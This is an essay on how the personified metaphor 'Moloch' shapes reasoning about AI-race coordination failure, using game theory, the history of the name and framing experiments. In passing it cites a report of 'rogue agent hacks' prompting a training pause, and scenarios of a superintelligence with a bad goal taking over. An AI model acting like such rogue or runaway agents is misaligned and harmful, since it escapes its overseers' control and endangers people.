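# Personified Metaphors for Coordination Failure and How They Shape Reasoning about AI Risk

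## Coordination failure and the habit of giving it a face

A coordination failure is an outcome worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. Overfishing is the textbook case. Each boat gains by catching a little more, but when every boat does so, after some years there is little left to catch. Many researchers and executives think the companies building artificial intelligence are in a similar position, since each has reasons to move faster than they would all choose to move together. Some people call this process "Moloch", after a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children, a usage the blogger Scott Alexander introduced in 2014. The name is a personification, which describes something that is not a person as if it had wants, plans or a will. Linguists and psychologists have long studied whether such wording changes how people reason, mostly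 on topics unrelated to AI.

The same episode can sound very different with and without the name Moloch. A version with the name might read, "Two AI companies had sworn to hold back dangerous systems. Moloch wanted those promises, so he set the companies against each other until both laid their promises on his altar, though neither wished to."

Those sentences are made up, but people do talk this way. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a podcast episode, *Visualizing Moloch*, about a short film on the AI race. The editors who introduced Ken Mogi's essay *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom* wrote that addictive social media, nuclear arsenals and the race towards dangerous AI "all have Molochian dynamics to blame".

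The episode can be described without the name. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules for guarding against severe harm. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

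Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had earlier committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declined to make such a commitment alone, citing "a collective action problem". If one developer stopped while others went on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It still promised to delay if it had a clear lead, or if it had strong evidence that all its close competitors could show they had contained catastrophic risk. One executive, in a quotation Semafor took from TIME, said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors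 are blazing ahead."

Both versions describe the same pressure, but only the company version lets a reader check the reasons, notice that Anthropic acted on a danger it expected but had not yet faced, and ask whether its managers could have decided otherwise.

### A game with two companies

The simplest way to explain the pressure is with a game in which two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will do. The table lists A's payoff first and then B's, in arbitrary units where more is better.

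| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A earns one unit more by being fast in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, so both go fast and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful.

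Neither company can fix this alone. If A switches to careful while B stays fast, A's payoff drops from 2 to 1. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one here is for both companies to go fast, which both like less than both being careful. Talking does not help much either. If B promises to be careful and A believes it, A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. The companies end up with a result neither wants, even though neither is malicious or stupid.

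This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard labels. The sole defector earns the temptation T (here 4), two cooperators each earn the reward R (3), two defectors each earn the punishment P (2), and a lone cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S (1). The dilemma depends only on the order T > R > P > S. If the payoffs were 400, 30, 2 and 1, both companies would still go fast, and both would still do worse than if they had cooperated.

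The order of the payoffs matters, however. If two fast companies did better than two careful ones, the game would be what *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies as Deadlock, in which the players lose nothing when both go fast. Companies also choose repeatedly and can watch each other, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes but a single-round game does not.

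The diagnosis of coordination failure now appears in ordinary news coverage. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories held that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", and Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the real payoffs fit a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing does not serve even the racer's own interest.

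Economists often use "coordination failure" more narrowly, for cases in which the better outcome would be stable once the players reached it. In the table above, the better outcome is not stable, because each careful company would still be tempted to stop being careful to get the 4. Writers on AI mostly use the wider sense, which includes the prisoner's dilemma.

### From two companies to many

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a multipolar trap as a competition among many players where whoever sacrifices a shared value gains an edge, so all of them end up sacrificing it. "Multipolar" means only that there are several centres of power and none above the others.

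The two-company table shows the mechanism. When both companies are careful, each gets 3. If A goes fast, it gets 4 and B gets 1. If B then goes fast too, each gets 2, so A has lost its lead and both are one unit worse off than at the start. Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's glossary, gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with colleagues who are doing the same. The pool of grant money does not grow, so the extra hours are lost, but a scientist who refuses to put them in soon loses out to one who does.

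In a race to the bottom, the sacrifice comes in steps. If five companies each test a new model for twelve weeks before release, one might cut its testing to ten weeks to reach customers first. Once the other four also cut to ten, the old order of release returns, but every model gets two weeks' less testing. Then one of them might try eight. The multipolar trap is the companies' situation, and the race to the bottom is the descent from twelve weeks to ten to eight. Anthropic uses the phrase in this sense in its policy, where it presents the promises that depend on competitors' conduct as a way to avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" on safety.

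How far the descent goes depends on circumstances. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces a passage in which Alexander writes that the sacrificed value is "gone forever" and that, seen from inside a badly coordinated system, the result is impossible to avoid. But he also names things that hold the process back, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination. He expects technology to weaken them, but a reader can accept his description of the trap without accepting that forecast.

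### How a metaphor works

"Moloch", "trap" and "race to the bottom" are metaphors, and so is much ordinary speech about abstract things. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson based a theory on this. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) describes a metaphor of the form "A is B" as a partial mapping of the structure of B onto A. Linguists now call B the source and A the target. The source is usually something people know from experience, such as a person, a beast, a journey or a fight, and the target is something harder to picture.

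Lakoff and Johnson's best-known example is "argument is war". War has adversaries, positions, attacks, retreats and the goal of victory. English speakers apply this structure to conversation when they talk of defending a position, shooting down an objection, gaining ground or losing. The metaphor shapes what people infer as well as the words they use, so someone who thinks of a discussion as a war will expect it to end with a winner. Lakoff and Johnson find the same pattern in "time is money". Money is a limited resource, so people treat time as one too, and speak of budgeting, wasting and investing it.

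The word "partial" matters in their definition because some of the source has no counterpart in the target, and much of the target has none in the source. An idea can be described as a plant that bears fruit or a commodity that will not sell. The plant metaphor draws attention to how ideas develop and leaves out that people trade them, while the commodity metaphor does the reverse. Lakoff and Johnson write that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights", and that people need several inconsistent metaphors to understand one abstract concept. In 1980 they argued from patterns in the expressions they had collected. This evidence shows how people talk and makes it plausible that they think along the same lines, but it does not measure anyone's judgement.

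### Metaphors with an agent and without one

In personification, the source of the metaphor is a person, or something with a person's mind. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), Lakoff and Johnson discuss everyday sentences in which inflation robs people of their savings or outwits the leading economists. They point out that the metaphor casts inflation specifically as an adversary, not just as a person. They argue that this both prompts and justifies particular government actions, such as declaring war on inflation, calling for sacrifices and installing a new chain of command. Casting inflation as a different kind of person would suggest different actions.

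Parts of the Moloch story fit the AI companies well. The worshippers are the competitors, the child is the value they give up, and the god's favour is the edge they gain by giving it up. The fit is good enough to explain why the name caught on. But the god himself matches nothing in the game, which has only two players, A and B. No third party collects the unit that each player loses, because that unit is never produced. Adding a god suggests that something wants this result, plans ahead, might resist an attempt to stop it, or could be defeated once and for all, and the payoffs do not support any of these ideas.

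Other common terms for the same situation name no agent. Ruby and Ravid define Moloch as "the personification of the forces" that coerce competitors, and a few lines later they call the situation "A trap." The word suggests a structure with someone caught inside, and although a real trap has a maker, the word draws no attention to one. "Tragedy of the commons" comes from the example of herders on a shared pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so together they ruin the pasture.

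Economists have applied that arithmetic to AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models N competing labs, each of which counts only one Nth of the danger its own speed adds but all of the benefit it gets from arriving early and improving its odds of winning the prize. Ignoring the rest of the danger by itself makes the threshold at which a lab stops speeding up N times as high as it would be if the labs chose together, and the contest for the prize raises it further. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also treats AI development as a coordination failure, and calls it a "tragedy" without giving it a villain.

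A metaphor without an agent still carries assumptions. "Tragedy" implies a bad end that the audience can see coming, and "race" implies a finishing line and a winner. The two-company game may have none of these.

Even the plain version of the February 2026 episode contains a figure of speech. "Anthropic changed its policy" is short for the acts of certain people at Anthropic. Lakoff and Johnson call this metonymy, the use of one thing to refer to another that is related to it. They distinguish it from personification because the word refers to real people. In their example, "Nixon bombed Hanoi", Nixon did not fly the planes, but speakers who put it that way hold him responsible. A listener can likewise trace "Anthropic" to a chief executive and a board, whereas "Moloch" does not refer to any real person.

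### Where the wording could make a difference

Such a name might affect a person's reasoning in four ways. One is whether they see the problem as a hostile force or as a set of payoffs that happen to be badly ordered.

Another is the future they expect. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He did not mention a demon, so a speaker can evidently make the future look fixed without one. Yet Axios had reported in July that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a security breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic a week before Bessent spoke. These pauses, which followed alarming incidents,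 show that "can't pause" can mean several different things, but not that a company could stop for long while its rivals went on.

The metaphor may also change which remedy a person prefers. There is evidence for this from experiments on how people reason about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), readers leaned towards catching and jailing criminals when a passage described crime in a fictional city as a beast, and towards social reform when it described crime as a virus.

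The last issue is blame. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly", as Axios reported. By contrast, a reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Meditations on Moloch* wrote, "So much of what's wrong with the world is the fault of no one." The reader was grateful for this insight and credited it to the name "Moloch".

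That gratitude is understandable, because game theory is dry and many people who could follow the table above would never think of it while reading the news. A memorable word lets them see that grant writing, arms races and AI development have something in common, and mention it without going through the payoffs each time. Lakoff and Johnson similarly argue that treating inflation as an adversary at least gives people a coherent account of losses whose causes no one really understands. "Moloch" does little harm as shorthand between people who know the game, because either can explain it on request.

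The metaphor becomes a problem when nobody translates it back into the payoff table. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Shared upside raises the 3 that both companies earn by being careful. Low exposure raises the 1 that a careful company gets when its rival is fast. Low advantage lowers the 4, and shared downside lowers the 2. The remaining factor, trust, achieves nothing with the current payoffs, because a company does better by going fast even if its rival is certain to be careful. Trust begins to matter if something pushes the 4 below the 3 and leaves the 2 above the 1, such as a loss of reputation that hits a fast company only when its rival is careful. Each company then does best by matching the other, so its choice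 depends on what it expects the other to do. A fine of more than one unit on every fast company would make care the better choice whatever the rival does, with or without trust. Someone thinking only of the demon has to go back to the table before asking which of these numbers a given law or agreement would change, and by how much.

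## How Moloch entered the discussion of AI

### From Leviticus to "Howl"

Moloch first appears in the Hebrew Bible. Leviticus forbids the Israelites to give him their children, but does not explain what the parents hoped to get in return. In 1935 the German scholar Otto Eissfeldt argued that the word originally meant a kind of sacrifice, and that later readers mistook it for a god's name. Scholars still disagree about this. If Eissfeldt was right, people had personified a practice as Moloch long before anyone used the name for competition.

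Later writers used the name for things that seemed to devour people. *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a dictionary's figurative definition: "A person or thing demanding or requiring a very costly sacrifice". It traces the poet Allen Ginsberg's use of the name to Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927), whose hero sees a factory machine turn into Moloch and swallow its workers.

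Ginsberg wrote "Howl" in 1955 and published it in 1956. Moloch's name occurs 39 times in the second part, by Language Log's count. Ginsberg's Moloch has machinery for a mind, money for blood and armies for fingers, and the poem also identifies him with prisons, banks, skyscrapers and Congress. He stands for industrial society as a whole, and the poem does not depend on competition. He is also partly inside the speaker, who complains that Moloch "entered my soul early" and in the same line abandons him. One person can walk away from Moloch in the poem, whereas a company that walks away from a multipolar trap leaves the trap in place and gives its rivals the advantage.

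### An earlier god, without a mind

Alexander's readers had already met a personified process in *An Alien God* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many people who accept Darwin's theory still picture evolution as a kindly designer who looks over nature and adds what would be useful. Yudkowsky called this designer the Evolution Fairy and argued that it does not exist. Rattlesnakes' rattles, for instance, spread because snakes with better ones left more copies of the genes for making them, not because humans benefit from the warning, as some people suppose.

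The same reasoning explains apparent generosity. Suppose a gene leads an animal to give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. The brother has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so the expected gain to copies of the gene is 3 × ½ = 1.5. This is more than the 1 unit given up, so the gene can spread without anyone planning it. Cruel outcomes can also arise without a planner. Old elephants starve when their last teeth wear out. A painless death would not reduce the number of young elephants, but it would not increase it either, so nothing selects for it. Because no one chose this outcome, a person who wanted to plead for the elephants would have, in Yudkowsky's words, "no one to argue with."

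The LessWrong page *Evolution as Alien God* calls evolution a god to show that it has no mind, because "People don't stop anthropomorphizing just because you tell them to." Someone can recite that evolution has no mind and still wonder what it is planning next. The page therefore suggests asking what sort of god would have made these particular animals. It would have to be immensely powerful and unbelievably stupid, take a million years over a new design, and work against itself by making wolves to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape wolves. Yudkowsky's candidate was Azathoth, a "blind idiot God" from the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. "Blind" and "idiot" remove the foresight and the plan that the word "god" would otherwise suggest.

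The correction is hard to keep up. Eleven days later, according to the dates on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, Yudkowsky published *Thou Art Godshatter*, in which he called genetic fitness "the sole and absolute obsession of the blind idiot god", though a process cannot be obsessed. He was joking, and made that plain in the next paragraph by bringing back the Evolution Fairy, but the joke depends on readers knowing the earlier essay. He did not test whether the personification left anyone with fewer false beliefs about evolution than a plain explanation would have.

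### The question Alexander asked

In July 2014 Alexander was reading *Superintelligence*, a book on advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On 13 July he posted *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), which discusses a passage about a "multipolar" future in which billions or trillions of digital beings compete for bare survival. *Meditations on Moloch* followed on 30 July. One version opens with Alexander's reading list for the month: Bostrom's book, Ginsberg's poem and an essay by the philosopher Nick Land. He wrote that the three seemed to be groping at different parts of the same elephant.

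He begins by asking who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He retells a scene from the *Principia Discordia*, a mock scripture, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere hurt one another. She asks what is wrong with that, if it is what they want. The man protests that nobody wants it and everybody hates it. "Oh. Well, then stop", she answers. The answer is funny because it treats humanity as one person who could stop.

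Ginsberg's answer to the puzzle is that Moloch does it. Alexander says nobody believes that an ancient demon causes everything, but he values the answer because anyone who pictures the system as having a will of its own soon notices how far it "isn't an agent." This is close to Yudkowsky's method, in which a reader looks for the villain who wants the outcome, finds only people who would rather stop, and learns that no villain is necessary. The method works only if the reader goes on to look, rather than accepting Moloch as the explanation.

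Alexander's first illustration, adapted from Bostrom, is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, including this one. All the citizens hate the shocks, but each complies because the others would kill anyone who didn't, and the others would do so because they fear being killed themselves.

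He then lists fourteen cases from ordinary life and theory. The clearest is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, and a filter that stops that waste costs $300 a month. If *k* farms have no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
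|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | no such farm |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | no such farm | $0 |

An owner who disconnects the filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the farm's own waste, a gain of $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. Each disconnection therefore reduces the farms' combined profit by $700, and a thousand of them wipe out the $700,000 that the farms could have earned together. In Alexander's story, a farmer called Steve disconnects first and others copy him. When Steve's own profit has fallen to $600, he proposes a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999, and others start to abandon the pact.

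Alexander uses the name Moloch for both the country of electric shocks and the fish farms, without discussing how they differ. The shock country is a coordination failure in the economists' narrow sense. If all the citizens stopped obeying on the same day, no one would have any reason to start again, because no one would be left to punish them, so they need only a signal that everyone trusts. The fish farms are a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Even if all the farmers reconnected their filters on the same day, each could still make $299 more a month by disconnecting, so they need something that continues to work afterwards, such as a fine of more than $299 a month.

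The other cases range from arms races to cancer, in which cells that copy themselves at the body's expense crowd out those that do not. In the last four, something outside the competition, usually social stigma, prevents a full race to the bottom, so the result is wasteful but not ruinous. Alexander notes, for example, that only 9% of Americans liked Congress, while 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person. Each member does what local voters reward, which harms the institution as a whole.

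Alexander also uses a metaphor without a demon, comparing society to a river. He writes that an observer can predict a society's institutions by assuming that people obey incentives, just as someone who knows the terrain can predict a river's course by assuming that water obeys gravity. People can change the incentives, as they can dig canals, but only when they have some incentive to do so. The comparison conveys most of the essay's argument without giving the river a will, but few people who repeat the essay's title mention it.

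### What holds the traps back, and what might not

If the traps were as strong as this suggests, life should already have fallen to bare subsistence. Alexander gives four reasons why it has not, including spare resources and physical limits. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat far more than they need until the rest arrive, and he thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty. Physical limits matter because even a slaveholder who cares only about output has to let enslaved people eat and sleep.

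He calls the next restraint utility maximization, meaning that many competitors can win only by giving people what they want. A coffee plantation must grow coffee that customers will buy and pay wages that workers will accept. He calls this protection fragile because if a poisonous pesticide raises the yield and customers do not know about it, owners who use it will outcompete those who refuse. The last restraint is coordination, which he reduces to agreements plus a way of enforcing them. Governments coordinate people this way, but so do guilds, friendships and classmates who shun cheats.

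He then argues that technology weakens all four. Digital minds that could copy themselves in moments would soon use up any surplus. Machines do not need sleep. A plantation owner with coffee-picking robots no longer has to offer terms that workers will accept, and people without wages are not customers either. He concedes that the internet helps people organise, but says it also supports markets that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligent machine would hold most of the power in the world and could ignore everyone else's agreements.

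Alexander describes two ways this could end. In one, a machine converts the universe into something worthless, such as paperclips. In the other, digital copies of people compete so hard that they give up art, then love, and finally consciousness. AI enters the essay as the technology that removes the last restraints. The essay hardly mentions the race between AI companies, which is what most people now mean when they call AI development Molochian.

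Alexander's account of the restraints is better supported than his forecast. He can point to working examples of each restraint, but the forecast concerns what happens as technology "approaches infinity", so little follows from it about any particular decade. He also says less about technology that helps enforcement, such as the satellites that let governments count each other's missile silos.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on another blog, challenges a different assumption. It argues that Alexander treats people as wholly selfish, and that making them only 95% selfish would go a long way towards letting niceness win. The fish farms are a hard case for this view. A farmer who values a dollar in a neighbour's pocket at five cents would count the $999 of harm from disconnecting the filter as about $50, well short of the $299 gain. The farmer would keep the filter on only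 if they valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. A little kindness would be enough where the private gain is smaller or the harm to others greater, so the outcome depends more on these amounts than on whether people are nice in general.

### Moloch, Gnon and Elua

The second half of the essay introduces another figure alongside Moloch, "Gnon", which is Land's name for the order of nature and is roughly the initials of "Nature and Nature's God" read backwards. According to Alexander, Land thinks that societies which defy natural law decline, so people should submit to it. Alexander replies that survival does not show that a practice is good. Evolution produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars, and competition between societies could favour customs just as cruel. Submitting does not guarantee survival either, because the next round of competition may destroy those who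 submit.

Alexander sets Elua against these powers. Elua, a god from Jacqueline Carey's *Kushiel* fantasy novels, stands for art, love, science and other things people care about for their own sake. He looks weak but keeps surviving, and "No one knows exactly how." Alexander concludes that only another god can kill Moloch. He hopes people will build one in the form of a superintelligence that shares human values, which he calls a Gardener.

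Alexander's stated purpose in introducing the demon was to show that the system is not an agent, but by the end of the essay Moloch is offering worshippers power if they throw what they love most into the flames. Alexander writes that the current rulers of the universe "want us dead". In one sentence he calls competition and optimization "blind idiotic processes" and adds that "they fully intend" to leave humanity nothing. A Harvard course website lists the essay as "part neoreligious manifesto", which is a fair description of these pages.

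Alexander links to Yudkowsky's essay and also calls evolution a "blind idiot alien god". But Azathoth and Moloch invite different conclusions. Moloch must have a mind to offer a bargain and keep to its terms, whereas no one can bargain with Azathoth, who is unaware that anyone is there.

Unlike genes, the people who run AI companies can understand the payoffs they face and could agree to behave differently. Neither god metaphor captures this difference between evolution and competition among companies.

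### From blog posts to podcasts

It is easy to show that people used the name Moloch after 2014 but harder to show that it changed what they thought, because most of them already worried about competition and many heard the name and the argument together.

Specialists took up the idea first. In an early response, *Moloch: optimisation, "and" vs "or", information, and sacrificial ems*, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told readers to read the essay and added that the institute "may try to do some research" on the idea. This interest in a new research topic is a modest kind of influence.

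Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when a person can expect to do better than established institutions. Ruby and Ravid cite the book, and particularly its chapter "Moloch's Toolbox", as the formal treatment of the topic. In the chapter, a cynical economist explains human society to a visitor from a better-organised world. She sorts failures into three kinds. Sometimes the people who decide would gain nothing, or would lose, by doing what helps others. Sometimes they cannot get reliable information that someone else has. And some systems are broken in several places at once, so no single person's change improves anything. The chapter title mentions Moloch, but the explanations refer to doctors, investors, voters and what each of them stands to gain. They also cover failures that are not multipolar traps, since a decision-maker can lack information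 without competing with anyone.

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, did much to popularize the name Moloch. Her 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Liv Boeree*, has a chapter of about half an hour on Moloch. That November she recommended Alexander's essay on Twitter as "Long but worth it." On 16 March 2023 she appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*, which moves from photo filters and scientific citations to artificial intelligence. Her long conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about global catastrophic risks, has chapters called "Bad People or Bad System?" and "Moloch Driving AI Development", as listed in Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*.

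Later that year she gave a TED talk on AI and competition. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, one commenter guessed that what mattered most was how much company leaders would lose if they stopped "playing the Moloch game", using the name but still reasoning about payoffs. The cardiologist Eric Topol met her at a TED event devoted to AI and later introduced her to his podcast listeners in *Liv Boeree*. This brought "Moloch traps" to an audience that may never have heard of Alexander.

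Boeree most likely got her version of the legend from Alexander's essay, or from someone who had read it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, in November 2023, she traced the name to "an old Bible story" about a war-obsessed cult whose members sacrificed their children to win battles. Leviticus mentions the sacrifice but no promise of victory. Alexander's essay has both, calling Moloch the god who takes babies in exchange for success in war, and Boeree had recommended the essay a year earlier. She went on to define Moloch without personifying it, as "misaligned game theoretic incentives".

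### Tegmark's villain

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used the name Moloch in an April 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Weeks earlier, the institute had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The episode's notes list Alexander's essay among the works mentioned.

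Tegmark's account of Moloch on the Lex Fridman Podcast fits the payoff table. According to a summary of the interview, he said that Moloch pits people against each other in a race to the bottom. He described the heads of the leading companies as idealists caught in such a race, whose shareholders could replace them if they slowed down alone, and said that a public demand for all of them to pause together would give them cover. He gave overfishing and beauty filters as further examples, and pointed out that people have long fought Moloch with tools such as arms control treaties.

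Later in the interview, Tegmark used the name for the harm caused by pursuing a single goal for too long. Daily Kos' *If you worry about Late Capitalism worry about AI* (2023) includes a listener's rough transcript of the passage. In it, Tegmark describes a mathematical result showing that pursuing a single goal improves matters at first but almost always makes them much worse if it goes on long enough. He says that capitalism has pursued profit in this way and that a superintelligent machine might do the same with its own goal. Anyone who worries about one should worry about the other, because "it is the same villain in both cases. It is Moloch."

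A machine with a badly chosen goal is a different danger from a coordination failure. It could do the same damage without any rivals, and an agreement between competitors would not correct its goal. The two dangers can combine, as Tegmark says, when companies chasing profit build reckless AI. Calling both Moloch helps readers remember that connection, but it also makes their different mechanisms easy to miss.

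A post on Daily Kos comes closest to showing that the name had an effect. Its writer reports that the interview changed their mind about how urgent the problem was, and that they found Tegmark convincing "if for no other reason" than that he brought capitalism into his analysis. Tegmark used the word Moloch to connect capitalism with AI, but he also connected them without it, through the argument about single goals, so it is unclear whether the word or the argument persuaded the writer. The writer then explained the term to other readers as "an inherent principle which nips at our heels", and joked about Moloch pursuing them while they tried to finish the post. This idea of pursuit is not in Alexander's definition or Tegmark's argument.

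Another listener reacted more coolly. Arkimedz's *Understanding Moloch*, posted in May 2023, called Moloch "an interesting abstraction and difficult to understand at first" and tried to work out what it meant. The Wikipedia article was mostly about the Bible, but it had a more relevant line about a circle of Munich writers who, around 1900, had used the name for a person ruled by cold rationalism. That line led Arkimedz to Alexander's definition. The name prompted this listener to investigate, as Alexander had hoped it would, but did not make the idea clear by itself.

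The investor Sriram Krishnan, who later advised the White House on AI, posted in January 2023 that he was rereading Alexander's essay. The post does not show whether the essay influenced anything he did. Batu El and James Zou titled their 2025 study of competing language models *Moloch's Bargain*, and Language Log worked out the reference by finding Alexander in the bibliography. The Future of Life Institute's episode on the short film, with Tom Cozens as guest, followed on 29 September 2026.

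These uses are less independent than they look in a list. Four weeks before Tegmark spoke to Fridman, Boeree appeared on the podcast of the institute Tegmark co-founded. Fridman had already interviewed her, and the institute was still using the name in 2026. In these cases, the name spread through a fairly small network with a large audience. The same diagnosis also appears without the name, as in Anthropic's 2026 policy and the employees' petition.

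### Other gods and monsters

Other personifications draw attention to things that Moloch leaves out, including one that Alexander invented himself. In his story "The Goddess of Everything Else" (2015), a Goddess of Cancer orders living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. The Goddess of Everything Else cannot repeal the order, so she shows them that they can obey it better by working together. Cells that join into bodies outbreed cells that do not, and later people who trade and form communities outdo those who only fight. Alexander's essay on Moloch left Elua's survival a mystery, and the story offers an explanation, which is that competition between groups can reward cooperation inside them. The groups may still not cooperate with each other, as when people within an AI company work together very well to beat a rival company.

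*Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* retells Alexander's scene with the goddess and adds a war god called Bakkalon. Under Bakkalon, mercy, tolerance and whatever else "does not support the war effort" will one day fall. Bakkalon represents only one kind of the competition that Moloch stands for, in which losers are conquered rather than left behind. This metaphor fits armies better than companies, because a company can lose a market and survive.

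Another reply to Alexander proposed Mot, the Canaanite god of death, as a god of scarcity, which usefully separates scarcity from coordination failure. Alexander's fish farmers ruin themselves on a lake that could make them all comfortable, and better rules would be enough to save them. If the lake held too few fish to feed everyone, even the best rules could only divide the shortage. Someone who blames Moloch for a shortage will look for an agreement when people need more food.

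In occultism, an egregore is a group mind formed from its members' shared thoughts. People now use the word half seriously for movements, nations and companies that seem to have a character of their own. An egregore has members who believe in it and could stop believing, but Moloch needs no believers, since the fish farmers would disconnect their filters even if they despised the arrangement. The egregore is therefore a better metaphor for loyalty inside one company than for rivalry between several.

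In "Dude, you broke the future!", a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. A company pursues profit by following procedures that outlast any employee, much as an imagined AI might pursue paperclips. A corporation is less fictional than Moloch, because it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, and regulators can summon its directors. But Stross's metaphor describes one company at a time. It does not explain why two companies in a prisoner's dilemma keep racing when both would prefer a slower race.

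The plainest alternative is the AI researcher Andrew Critch's phrase "robust agent-agnostic processes", which doesn't personify the problem. Critch uses it, in a post that Ruby and Ravid file under Moloch, for processes that would continue much as before if other people or machines took over the individual roles. Someone could apply the idea to an AI company by asking whether a different chief executive, facing the same rivals and investors, would have made the same decision. The answer will vary from case to case. The phrase is also hard to remember.

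## What experiments show about metaphor and judgement

People usually meet the name Moloch together with an argument, as the Daily Kos writer did, but an experiment can separate the effects of the two. Researchers divide people into groups at random, give each group the same facts in different words, and then ask everyone the same question. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording has had a framing effect. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime, and researchers disagree about what they show.

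### Beast or virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a literal beast or virus. Everyone who imagined a wild beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. Those who imagined a virus all wanted to find out where it came from and stop it spreading, for instance with a vaccine or hygiene lessons. The researchers expected readers to apply the same ideas to crime if a text compared crime to a beast or a virus.

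In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report about the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and was "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two people who did not know which version each student had seen sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools or more jobs. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

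In the next report, only one metaphorical noun differed between versions. Some participants read "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and others read "a virus" instead of "a beast". The gap among these online participants was almost as large as before. Many of them had asked for more police, which could mean prevention or punishment, so the researchers had also asked what police officers are for. When they used those replies to classify the ambiguous answers, the gap grew from 17 percentage points to 22.

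Just thinking about beasts or viruses did not change people's proposals. Participants who gave a synonym for "beast" before reading a report with neither word made similar proposals to those who gave a synonym for "virus". The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the last sentence, even though readers saw it just before answering. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor influences how people understand what follows. A phrase like "defense systems" may mean one thing to a reader already thinking of a predator and another to one thinking of an infection.

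People who have to invent a solution might write whatever comes to mind first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore asked 939 people to choose from a list that included more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, and welfare and jobs. Two of the three experiments added neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, which the researchers counted as enforcement. The metaphor still affected people's choices, but less than when they had to propose their own solutions.

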